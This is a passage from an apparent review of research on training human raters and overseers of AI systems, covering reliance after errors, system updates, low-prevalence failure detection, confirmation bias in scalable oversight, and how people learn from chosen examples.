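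If people think this way, a failure on an easy task should lower their confidence more than a failure on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Each person watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching ones with seven. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either in the simplest diagrams or in the most complex ones. Participants then stated how much they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

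People offered 27 cents on average after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Those who had seen errors on easy diagrams offered 23 cents and those who had seen them on hard diagrams offered 25, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.161). The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of five cents. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams reduced people's general expectations of AI slightly more (p = 0.036), so the evidence is mixed.

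People also adjusted their offers less than the tool's record would justify. Someone who expected its success rate to continue, and wanted only to maximise their average earnings, would offer 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants' offers fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have offered little after one error because they doubted their own ability.

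Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors if it is easy to recognise. In both conditions, all the errors were at one end of the difficulty scale, and the diagrams appeared roughly in order from simple to complex or the reverse. Real failures are rarely so orderly, and the researchers have not yet compared clear patterns with confusing ones. Still, their explanation suggests that examples can correct people's expectations if they make it obvious where the system fails.

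### Showing where a lesson stops

An overseer may generalise too far from a single demonstration. After seeing a language model summarise a difficult legal judgment correctly, they may trust it to copy the dates from a simple letter. If they see it get a date wrong, they may stop using it for legal summaries, where it would have helped. Showing only successes or only failures makes this worse. Similarly, people who had seen a car merge only in front of others expected it always to do so.

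A trainer can keep people from applying a lesson too broadly by using contrastive cases again, this time pairing each example with the most similar case in which the opposite decision is best. For the clerk, the pair could be a printed receipt and a handwritten one from the same restaurant for the same amount. The description should also cover both kinds of case, for example "reliable on printed receipts, but not on handwritten ones, even neat ones".

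Asking trainees to write down the lesson they learned is an easy way to find out whether they have drawn it too broadly. Trainers can then test them on cases just outside those where the lesson applies. Trainers need to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because someone who never uses the system would get full marks on a test that contains only its failures.

Pairs of this kind contain more failures than ordinary work does. The people who watched the diagram tool offered less for it the more errors they saw, so trainers should tell trainees how often the system fails in ordinary work.

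Examples can teach people when to rely on an AI system only if its failures form regions that someone can describe. The real question-answering model that Mozannar and colleagues analysed had few such regions, and a better system may have even fewer. If its remaining mistakes look random, an organisation would do better to decide what people check based on how much harm a mistake would cause.

### When an update makes the lessons wrong

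Even accurate lessons can become outdated when a developer updates the system. Suppose a new version of the expense checker makes 10 mistakes on the printed receipts and 3 on the handwritten ones, reducing its total from 45 to 13. A clerk who still follows the old lessons will accept its verdicts on printed receipts and decide alone on handwritten ones. The clerk's total will then rise from 15 mistakes to 20, although accepting every verdict would reduce it to 13.

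*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that updates to AI systems have substantially reduced how well people and the systems perform together, and that performance recovered as people gradually revised their expectations. The paper argues that the danger is greatest for users who knew the old version well and were confident in it. Successful onboarding produces such users. They may not notice the change by themselves. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often continued to trust a system after an update had made it worse.

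Developers can reduce the problem by choosing updates that fit what users have learned, as Bansal and colleagues (2019) propose in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. A version of the expense checker that made 5 mistakes on printed receipts and 20 on handwritten ones would be less accurate by itself than the version that made 13, but it would keep the clerk's total at 15 without new training. Choosing it only makes sense if retraining is slow or expensive, because a retrained clerk would do better with the more accurate version.

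Short descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail may be a quick way to retrain people. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who read such descriptions learned faster when to override the system in two of three tasks, one involving reviews and the other photographs of birds. The paper suggests that new descriptions could also update people's expectations after a system changes, but the experiment did not test this.

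When an AI system is updated, an organisation can check whether its teaching set is still accurate by running the new version on the same examples. If the system now succeeds on a case that used to illustrate a failure, or the reverse, the trainer should check more cases of that kind and replace the example if the best decision has changed. The old examples will not reveal new kinds of failure, so the check should also include a fresh random sample. Overseers who have already been trained also need to hear about the changes, ideally with the old and new outputs side by side.

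## Training raters to find rare failures: the mix of examples and what is seen first

Most teaching sets contain far more failures than ordinary work does, because trainees need to see many failures to learn to recognise them. The examples also teach trainees how common to expect failures to be, which affects how readily they report one. A rater may know what an unsupported claim looks like and still let many pass, because they think failures are so unlikely that only a glaring one convinces them.

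### How much evidence a rater demands

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well raters can tell failures from acceptable outputs and how readily they report a failure. It assumes that each output gives the rater some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Failures give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so some acceptable outputs look worse than some failures. In the standard version, the evidence from each kind of output follows a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread.

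A rater's sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The decision criterion is the amount of evidence the rater requires before calling an output a failure. Learning to check claims against their source increases sensitivity, whereas merely becoming more suspicious lowers the criterion, so the rater catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

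A team can calculate both from test results. If H is the share of failures a rater catches and F is the share of acceptable outputs the rater wrongly flags, then

d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into standard deviations. The criterion c is 0 for a rater who leans neither way and positive for one who is reluctant to report failures.

The best criterion depends on prevalence, the share of outputs that are failures. If acceptable outputs give 0 units of evidence on average and failures give d', a rater makes the fewest errors by flagging everything above

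k = d'/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d',

where p is the prevalence. The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second raises the cut-off when failures are rare.

For a rater with a d' of 2, the best cut-off at 50% prevalence is 1. With that cut-off, the rater catches 84% of failures and flags 16% of acceptable outputs. At 2% prevalence, the best cut-off rises to 2.95, and the rater catches only 17% of failures and flags about 0.2% of acceptable outputs. The table gives the resulting counts for 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are failures.

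| Sensitivity | Criterion | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 2 | fewest errors at 50% prevalence | 168 | 1,555 | 1 in 10 |
| d' = 2 | fewest errors at 2% prevalence | 34 | 16 | 2 in 3 |
| d' = 2 | lowest cost at 2% prevalence, if a miss costs as much as ten false alarms | 116 | 356 | 1 in 4 |
| d' = 3 | fewest errors at 2% prevalence | 116 | 25 | 4 in 5 |

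The rater who minimises errors at 2% prevalence makes about 180 of them, and someone who never flagged anything would make 200, so this rater is barely more useful than no rater. Minimising errors is a poor goal if a missed failure does more harm than a false alarm. If a miss does as much harm as m false alarms, the best cut-off is found by replacing (1 − p)/p in the formula with (1 − p)/(mp). When m is 49, the greater harm of a miss exactly offsets the rarity of failures, and the best cut-off at 2% prevalence is the one that minimises errors at 50%.

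The raters in the last two rows of the table catch the same number of failures, but the one with a d' of 3 raises far fewer false alarms. Better discrimination therefore helps more than a change of criterion, and a teaching set needs enough failures to improve discrimination. A small random sample may contain no failures, as with transcripts picked for review.

An even mix of 100 outputs gives a rater 50 failures to learn from, but a rater who keeps the same criterion at work will raise about nine false alarms for every real failure. In theory, an organisation could choose a mix between an even one and the failure rate at work. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms and 2% of outputs fail at work, a rater who minimises errors on a teaching set with 17% failures will learn the right criterion. This assumes that people adopt the best criterion for the mix they see and keep it afterwards, and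 experiments support each assumption only in part.

### Five mixes for people who rate search results

*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) tested how the mix of training questions affects raters. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether products in an online shop's search results matched what the customer was looking for. A phone case, for example, is "Not Matching" for the search "iphone", although it is related. The other labels were "Matching", "Off Topic" and "Spam". In the test set, 82.67% of results were "Not Matching".

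The researchers divided 255 workers among five versions of the task, which differed only in the mix of correct answers among the training questions. Workers first had to complete 20 training questions, then got five more for every 20 results they judged. Whenever they got a training question wrong, they saw the right answer and the reason for it. The mix could therefore influence them throughout the task.

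| "Not Matching" in training | Accuracy of individual workers | Share of "Not Matching" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 90.9% |
| 23.3% | 70.8% | 89.5% |
| 47.3% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 91.5% |

Individual workers were most accurate when the training mix resembled the test set. But even these workers would have done better by answering "Not Matching" every time, which would have been right 82.67% of the time. They may have been more accurate than the other workers because they were readier to give the common answer, not because they understood the labels better. The averages imply that they wrongly answered "Not Matching" for about 37% of the results that belonged in another category. The figure was about 28% for workers trained on the most even of the five mixes, in which 47.3% of the examples were "Not Matching".

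Le and colleagues also combined the workers' answers by majority vote, with five judgements per result. The most even mix then did best, with 87.67% correct, compared with 85% for the mix that resembled the test set. Shared mistakes probably explain the reversal, since a vote cancels mistakes that differ from person to person but not an expectation that everyone has learned from the same examples. If the workers made mistakes independently, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time for the even mix, where individual accuracy was 74.9%, and about 93% of the time for the mix that resembled the test set, where it was 79%. The observed result is close to this estimate for the even mix but well below it for the other.

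The evidence for the even mix is suggestive at best. Le and colleagues report no significance tests, and the percentages imply a test set of about 600 results, so the two majority votes differed by only 16 results. Between 17 and 37 workers passed the training in each version. Some may also have done earlier versions of the task, in which about 80% of results were "Matching", and expected the same again. Still, the study gives a good reason to choose the training mix according to how a team will use the ratings, because a mix that makes individual raters more accurate may make the combined ratings of five raters less useful.

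Examples can influence people's work through their content as well as their labels. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding that crowd workers had helped to write. The examples in the workers' instructions often followed a recognisable pattern, which the workers reproduced, so it became over-represented in the data. Models trained on such data struggled with cases that did not follow the pattern. These workers wrote new items rather than judging existing ones, so the finding applies most directly to overseers who write test prompts for an AI system. If all the examples in their instructions are requests for dangerous recipes, they may write many of those and few tests for flattery or invented sources.

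### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied the effects of prevalence mostly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, compared performance on an artificial baggage-screening task when targets were common and when they were rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of missed targets rose from 7% to 30% as prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that professional screeners also missed rare targets, even though they had just finished their training.

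People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because they adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter at the lower prevalence, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. Each additional ten percentage points between the two prevalence levels increased the criterion shift by about half a standard deviation. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

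The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported more extreme results than large ones, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. But there is little doubt that the shift is toward a stricter criterion. They estimate that a future study's result should fall between −3.50 and −0.10, and negative values mean a stricter criterion.

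People who search for rare targets may also give up too soon. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, distinguish how much evidence people need to call something a target from how long they will search before answering that there is none. Similarly, a reviewer can stop reading a long agent transcript before reaching the step that went wrong.

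Raters may also miss rare failures because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and they attribute most misses to wandering attention. Someone who answers "no target" without looking properly will produce fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion. No choice of training examples will fully solve that problem, though shorter shifts might help.

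### Practice with frequent failures

Low prevalence has been hard to compensate for. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that increased detection of rare targets was short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people got feedback.

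*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a procedure in which people trained on 300 X-ray images of luggage, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images at 50% prevalence, with feedback. People missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. The initial training with 50% targets was not enough alone, because the effect of a practice block wears off within a few dozen images.

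Two later studies, one with airport screeners and one with specialists who look for cervical cancer in cell samples, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts improve sensitivity only where low prevalence had reduced it.

Chen and Howe tried to spread the practice over the whole task. In Australian breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and when they disagree, a third decides. The researchers compared a laboratory version of this with a scheme in which only one person made the first reading. The time saved went into extra images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and their purpose, and got feedback on them.

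In the first experiment, which used letters as targets, people with the extra images took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. They were probably also more willing to report a target, with odds of about 11 to 1. Evidence for better sensitivity was much weaker, at about 3 to 1, and a second experiment with shapes that looked more like tumours did not strengthen it. The researchers said they could not recommend a clinical trial. Only 13 people made the first readings under both schemes, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

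Although the scheme did not improve screening, it shows that extra failures can change people's criterion even when people know about the extra failures. An organisation can therefore add known failures to overseers' work without deceiving them. Wolfe and colleagues' version would add 40 practice outputs for every 100 real ones. At ten minutes per transcript, reviewers would spend almost seven extra hours on practice for every 100 real transcripts. The effort is worthwhile only if a missed failure does much more harm than a false alarm, or if reviewers can easily check what they have flagged.

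The practice failures also need to belong to the same category as the real ones. In another of the 2007 experiments that Chen and Howe describe, people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Similarly, a reviewer who sees many outputs with broken formatting may not get better at noticing invented citations.

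Researchers have also made people more willing to report targets by exaggerating how many they had missed. In a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues describe, this feedback made people too willing. The benefit would not justify using it on overseers, because it would mislead them about both the system and their own ability. Telling them how common failures really are, and how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, is more honest, although these experiments do not show how well that works.

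### When rare failures make people stricter about everything else

Falling prevalence can also have the opposite effect. In 2018, Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. The researchers found the same effect with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. They called it prevalence-induced concept change, because people widen a category as its clear instances become rare.

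Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested whether feedback could explain the difference from visual search in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They analysed the answers of 51 people, who each judged 600 dots with feedback on every answer and 600 without. In each part, half of the first 200 dots and a tenth of the remaining 400 came from the blue half of the colour range. As blue dots became rarer, people called fewer ambiguous dots blue when they had feedback and more when they had none. Their sensitivity changed little.

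The researchers suggest that people pay attention to different things in the two cases. With feedback, they can keep track of their mistakes. Without it, they know only how often they have said yes. A rater with a d' of 2 and an unchanged criterion illustrates what each would show as prevalence falls from 50% to 10%:

| What the rater can notice | At 50% prevalence | At 10% prevalence | Likely reaction |
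|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback: share of mistakes that are false alarms | 50% | 90% | flag less |
| Without feedback: share of outputs flagged | 50% | 23% | flag more |

Feedback also led people to narrow the category in a second experiment, which used shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded instead of colours. But without feedback, people widened the category only if they had not already done the part with feedback. Those who had done that part first kept the strict criterion they had just learned, so recent training can outweigh the tendency to widen a category, at least for a few hundred judgements.

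People also seem to widen categories less often in realistic tasks. Caruso and colleagues review experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which removing feedback eliminated the shift towards a stricter criterion but did not reliably reverse it. In a task with skin lesions, people widened the category only slightly. Widening may matter most for categories without a fixed boundary, such as "misleading" or "disrespectful", which raters can redefine.

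This could distort a company's view of its own progress. Suppose a new model gives far fewer misleading answers, but raters who get no feedback begin to flag mild exaggerations they would have accepted before. The measured failure rate might hardly fall, although the model has improved. A team can check for this by mixing in a fixed set of old outputs every month and seeing whether raters still give them the same verdicts. Any feedback the team gives should cover a balanced selection of cases. Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, feedback after every answer made people's criterion even stricter, by about another standard deviation.

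### Seeing the system's answer before judging it

How common failures are affects what an overseer expects before seeing a case. The system's answer then adds a specific expectation, and the overseer may look mainly for evidence that fits it (confirmation bias). Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, examined this risk for scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI models more capable than themselves.

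Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered difficult questions with the help of a language model. People and model together did better than either alone, and Bowman and colleagues attributed this partly to participants cross-examining the model. In 399 attempts at questions testing factual knowledge, however, Recchia and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 4.52 messages before a right answer and 5.60 before a wrong one (p = 0.013), and were most accurate when they wrote none. In a second task, with questions about long stories, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

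Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions. This strategy gets 82% of the answers right, which is better than the model alone, even though the person catches no mistakes on questions they couldn't have answered themselves. On harder questions, where the person knows only 5% of the answers, the total falls to 71.5%, barely above the model alone. The number of messages is not proof that people did this, since harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the original result is no longer evidence that people can judge answers beyond their own knowledge.

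The researchers then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could only chat with it got 69% right, significantly less than the model (p = 0.003). People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers got 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

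The main experiment gave people much more time. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants:

1. estimated how likely each of the two answers was to be right
2. read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time"
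3. revised their estimate
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI
5. gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer. They got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the others (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people who spent about 16 hours on research did no better than they would have by accepting every answer.

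Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought that only 39% were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. In the first of two recruitment waves, participants who received suggestions did significantly worse than those who received none, but this did not recur in the second wave.

The most worrying result is that people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. One participant, who had found nothing that contradicted a wrong answer, concluded that the AI must be right. Finding no contradiction supports an answer only to the extent that the search would have exposed a wrong one. Someone who believes an answer is 75% likely to be right, and whose research would expose four in ten wrong answers, should become 83% confident after finding no problem. If the research would expose only one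 in ten, confidence should rise to 77%.

Individual people can still be unlucky and find nothing, but on average, people who weigh evidence correctly lose confidence in wrong answers as they learn more. Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in wrong answers, which supports the view that they gave too much weight to anything that agreed with the model. The participants' research still helped somewhat, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

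However, the experiment does not establish that seeing the answer first caused the problem, because everyone saw it before doing any research and there was no comparison group. Online sources may also be confusing on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so people might have reached the same wrong conclusions without seeing its answer. The participants were not experts, and the researchers caution that people may show less bias when the answers are easier to evaluate or the oversight method is stronger.

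One such method is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. In earlier experiments, debate worked better than advice from a single model, but that model had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so accepting its advice without question was no better than guessing. A good model in ordinary use is wrong much less often, so blind acceptance is hard to beat. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges did better with such a method than with the answer a leading model had chosen for itself.

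Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight when failures are uncommon. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, a rater with a d' of 1 who minimises errors will get about 78% right, compared with 75% for someone who accepts everything. Yet the rater will catch more than a quarter of the wrong answers, while the other person will catch none. Anyone testing overseers should report the share of failures they catch and the share of acceptable outputs they flag, and compare both with blind acceptance.

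Asking raters for a first impression before they see an output may not protect them from its influence, because GPT-4's answer influenced participants in the main experiment even though they had recorded an estimate before reading it. They knew too little about the subjects for that estimate to carry much weight. A stronger precaution would be for raters to do their research before reading the answer, as a trainee could do with examples whose verdicts the trainer has hidden. When a rater has to read the answer to check it, the trainer can ask what they would expect to find if it were wrong and where they would look. Neither precaution has been tested directly yet, but a team could test the effect of researching first by giving two groups the same cases and showing one group the system's answer before the research and the other group afterwards.

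## Which effects come from human limits and which from the task

A rater who misses rare failures may have stopped paying attention, or may have noticed that most outputs are fine and adjusted to that. Both kinds of rater may get the same score on a test, but shorter shifts could help the first, while the second needs to know how serious a miss is. Researchers can separate such causes by changing one thing and holding the rest constant: the learner, the demands of the task, or what people believe about the examples.

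### Keep the examples and change the learner

If an effect disappears when a learner without a certain limit sees the same examples, the limit is probably the cause. Patil and colleagues made this comparison in simulation, using two learners that differed only in how many memories they consulted. The low-capacity learner did worse with the set of borderline lines than with random lines, while the high-capacity learner did better. The noisy labels in the random set raised the error of both learners, so this harm does not depend on a human limit.

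A model with adjustable parameters can fit people's answers for the wrong reasons, so a good fit is evidence that people resemble the low-capacity learner only if rival explanations fit worse. People might instead remember the lines perfectly but answer at random whenever their attention lapses. If that happened on 30% of test trials, the expected error would be 0.30 for each of the three designed sets and 0.33 for the random one. Random lines would then be the worst set, but people did worst with the borderline lines, so lapses alone cannot explain the result. The experiment does not rule out imprecise memory for each length, so it is stronger evidence for some memory limit than for the particular one in the model.

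Research on memory for colours shows how a fit can mislead. In 2017, Adam and colleagues briefly showed people up to six coloured squares and asked them to report every colour, in any order. After the third or fourth report, the answers looked like pure guesses. They concluded that visual working memory, which holds what a person has just seen, keeps about three items and nothing of the rest. Oberauer (2022), in *Little Support for Discrete Item Limits in Visual Working Memory*, ran four experiments with 23 or 24 people each, including two exact copies of one of the original experiments. In all four, participants as a group still had some information about the last square they reported.

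Oberauer analysed each person separately and found that guessing best explained the last answers of 10 to 15 people in each experiment, but not those of the others. He suggests that some people decide to guess on hard trials even though they remember a little. He also fitted a model that allows for both kinds of person to the original data. Those data were as compatible with nobody guessing consistently as with everybody doing so.

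The low capacity that Patil and colleagues estimated could similarly reflect how much effort people chose to make for a small online payment. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy would help test this. If the bonus made them much better at judging the borderline lines, low effort would explain part of the limit.

Comparing people with a machine is a less precise test, because the two differ in much more than memory. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, trained one neural network to teach concepts to another by choosing examples. If the two networks train together, they can develop a code where, for example, a picture of a giraffe stands for "dog". The student network learns very well from such examples, but they would be meaningless even to people with better memories.

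Milli and colleagues avoided the code by training the student on random examples before training the teacher to choose examples for it. To teach the concept "red", this teacher showed a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, which share only their colour. For concepts of this kind, 87% of its pairs shared only the defining properties, compared with 36% of random pairs and none of the pairs from networks that had trained together.

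The teacher's examples also helped people learn. Eighty people learned ten such concepts from two examples each. Those who saw the teacher's choices classified 76% of new pictures correctly, compared with 71% for those who saw random examples (p < 0.001). In a harder task, 60 people learned categories of lines with two typical lengths, again from two examples per category. They got 18% of the categories entirely right with the teacher's examples and 8% with random ones (p < 0.001).

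People still learned less than the student network did. Many seemed to assume that each category had a single typical length, so they accepted lines halfway between the two examples. Telling them that each category has two typical lengths might correct this mistake. A gap between human and machine learners is therefore not enough to show that people have reached a limit of memory or perception.

### Keep the task and relieve the limit

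Researchers cannot remove a person's memory limit, but they can give the person less to remember. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions*, did this with a simulated naval display. Each participant steered a ship among six numbered ships, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its moves. Of the other five, three headed for fixed points and two patrolled rectangular routes. Every computer-controlled ship departed from its pattern on about one in four moves.

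All ships moved whenever the participant did. After 5 to 35 moves, the participant had to name the hostile ship and say whether it was hunting or shadowing. Someone guessing would get both right about 8% of the time. On half the trials, each ship left a history trail, a line through its last nine positions.

In the first experiment, 33 people answered correctly in 66% of trials when they saw trails and 57% when they didn't (p = 0.007). They made roughly 15 to 16 moves either way, so the trails helped them get more out of the same amount of evidence. In the second experiment, another 33 people saw either three or six ships, with or without trails. Trails helped again (p = 0.01), and accuracy was higher with three ships (58%) than with six (47%; p < 0.001). The researchers' tests accounted for guessing being easier with three ships.

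Patton and colleagues conclude that working memory is an important limit in this task. To notice shadowing without trails, a person has to remember where several ships have been and compare those routes with their own ship's. But forgetting does not seem to be the whole problem, because the study did not find that trails helped more with six ships than with three, even though there was more to forget. The researchers suggest that extra ships mainly make it harder to find a suspect, which depends on attention, while trails help people work out what the suspect is doing.

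This division between attention and memory is plausible but not well established. Each person completed only nine trials in each of the four conditions. By a rough estimate, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in how much the trails helped. Trails may also reduce the demand on attention, since someone who has been watching one ship can look at another and see what it did in the meantime. The study gives clearer evidence that the display helped than of why it helped, because it did not measure memory load directly.

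Participants who saw trails still got a third of the answers wrong, and most of these errors cannot be due to noise in the ships' movements. If a participant keeps changing direction, a shadowing ship will copy about three moves in four, while an unrelated ship will match about one in four by chance. Someone who counted the matches for all six ships over 15 moves would identify the shadowing one about 99% of the time. Counting only the nine moves visible in the trails would identify it about 94% of the time. Participants may have watched the wrong ships, stopped too early or never thought of counting. A short lesson in what to compare might have helped them more than the trails did.

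One difficulty seems to come from the task itself. A hunting ship was much harder to detect if it started far away, but distance made little difference for a shadowing one. A distant hunter needs only slight changes of course to approach, so at first it moves like a ship passing by, and a better display cannot show a difference that isn't there yet. In the second experiment, trails did not significantly reduce the effect of distance (p = 0.68).

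In this study, people judged ships after two practice trials and did not learn from a teaching set. The closest evidence on learning from examples is that mixing categories helped much less when there was a pause between examples, which suggests that the benefit depends on memory. But in the HIV task the summary stayed on the screen, so the errors must have come largely from how people extrapolated.

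Neither the line-sorting experiment nor the driving experiment put people under time pressure or gave them a second task during training. Time pressure and second tasks are common ways to add to the load on memory and attention, but they would be a poor test for the borderline lines. The formula that Patil and colleagues used gives the following probabilities of correctly classifying a line at 0.75.

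| Memories the learner consults | After borderline lines | After clearly short and long lines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many as fitted (γ = 2.4) | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| As fitted (γ = 4.8) | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Twice as many (γ = 9.6) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Giving people a second task that halved their capacity would make them do worse with both sets of examples, but the difference between the sets would stay almost the same. Relieving memory, for example by keeping earlier lines on the screen, should reduce that difference considerably. A team that suspects a memory problem in its own training should therefore try making the examples easier to compare before making the task harder.

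The format of a lesson also matters when the trainer and the learner see different things. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that in a cooperative teaching game, this mismatch harmed teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances. If a reviewer's log viewer hides some of the fields on the trainer's screen, the reviewer might therefore learn more from an example than from a description, but still miss some nuances.

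### Keep the examples and change what people believe about them

People can draw different conclusions from the same examples depending on how they think somebody chose them. Suppose payments range from €0 to €100, and an AI agent may make those from €30 to €70 without approval. A trainee knows there is a permitted range but not where it lies, and sees two permitted payments, of €30 and €70.

If the trainee thinks the €30 and €70 payments are random entries from the payment log, any range that includes both payments is possible. When all such ranges are equally likely, the lower limit is €15 on average and the upper limit is €85. If the trainee knows that a trainer picked the payments to mark the limits, the range must be €30 to €70. But if the log happened to supply payments of €45 and €55, a trainee who thought a trainer had picked them would take them as the limits and wrongly report a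 payment of €60.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h).

Here h is a rule, d is a set of examples, and P(h) is how likely the learner thought the rule was before seeing the examples. The teacher tends to choose examples that would lead the learner to the right rule, and α sets how strong that tendency is. The learner asks which rule would have made a helpful teacher choose these examples. Each equation depends on the other, so solving them means finding a teacher's strategy and a learner's strategy that are consistent with each other. In the payments example, the teacher marks the limits because the learner will take them as limits, and the learner takes them that way because a helpful teacher would mark them.

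Shafto and colleagues tested the idea with 73 students in a task called the rectangle game. A teacher who knows where a rectangle is hidden on a board marks points as inside or outside it, and a learner then has to draw the rectangle. Students who played the teacher put inside points mostly in the corners and outside points close to the edge. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points near opposite corners, while learners without a teacher did not.

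*Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) describes the rectangle game as evidence that helpful points teach people less if they believe the points are random. The published experiment did not test this. Learners without a teacher picked their own points, so the groups did not see the same examples. The experimenters also analysed where the points lay within the drawn rectangles, not how accurate the rectangles were.

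A second experiment by Shafto and colleagues did hold the examples constant. They first asked 28 people to choose the three lines from a set of 27 that would best teach somebody how long the lines in the set tend to be. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long one. Another 84 people then saw three lines chosen either by a teacher or at random. The researchers told half of each group that a teacher had chosen the lines and the other half that the lines were a random sample. Everyone then rated how likely each of nine new lines was to belong to the same category.

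People who believed a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths than people who believed the lines were chosen at random (F(1,80) = 10.70, p < 0.005). The difference was roughly 0.7 standard deviations, judging from the F value and the number of participants. It did not depend significantly on how the lines had really been chosen.

| Who chose the lines | What people believed | Range of lengths they accepted |
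|---|---|---|
| A teacher | chance | widest |
| Chance | chance | second widest |
| A teacher | a teacher | third widest |
| Chance | a teacher | narrowest |

The people given the two false descriptions ended up at the extremes, and those given the true ones fell in between. This is good evidence that beliefs about the selection change what people conclude. It does not directly show that knowing about the teacher makes people more accurate, because a narrower range is more accurate only if the true range is narrow.

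Only one paragraph of the instructions varied. People looked at the same kinds of lines in the same way, and the correct answer stayed the same, so neither the task nor a limit of perception or memory can explain the difference. The effect also appears in learners that have no human limits. Ouyang and Frank asked 39 people to teach rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", by writing examples. These teachers often followed a correct string with a near copy that broke the rule. The researchers gave the examples to two computer programs. The first treated them as the choices of a helpful teacher, and the second treated them as random strings. The first program generally did better, and in one setting it gave the right rule a probability of about 0.8 instead of 0.25. Each program had only three rules to choose from, so the advantage might be smaller in realistic problems.

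People who only saw the simulated car merge in front of other cars may also have made errors partly because they thought somebody had picked typical drives. Telling half of the viewers how the program picked the drives would show how much of the error comes from this assumption and how much from copying what they remember.

### When a demonstrator acts for an audience

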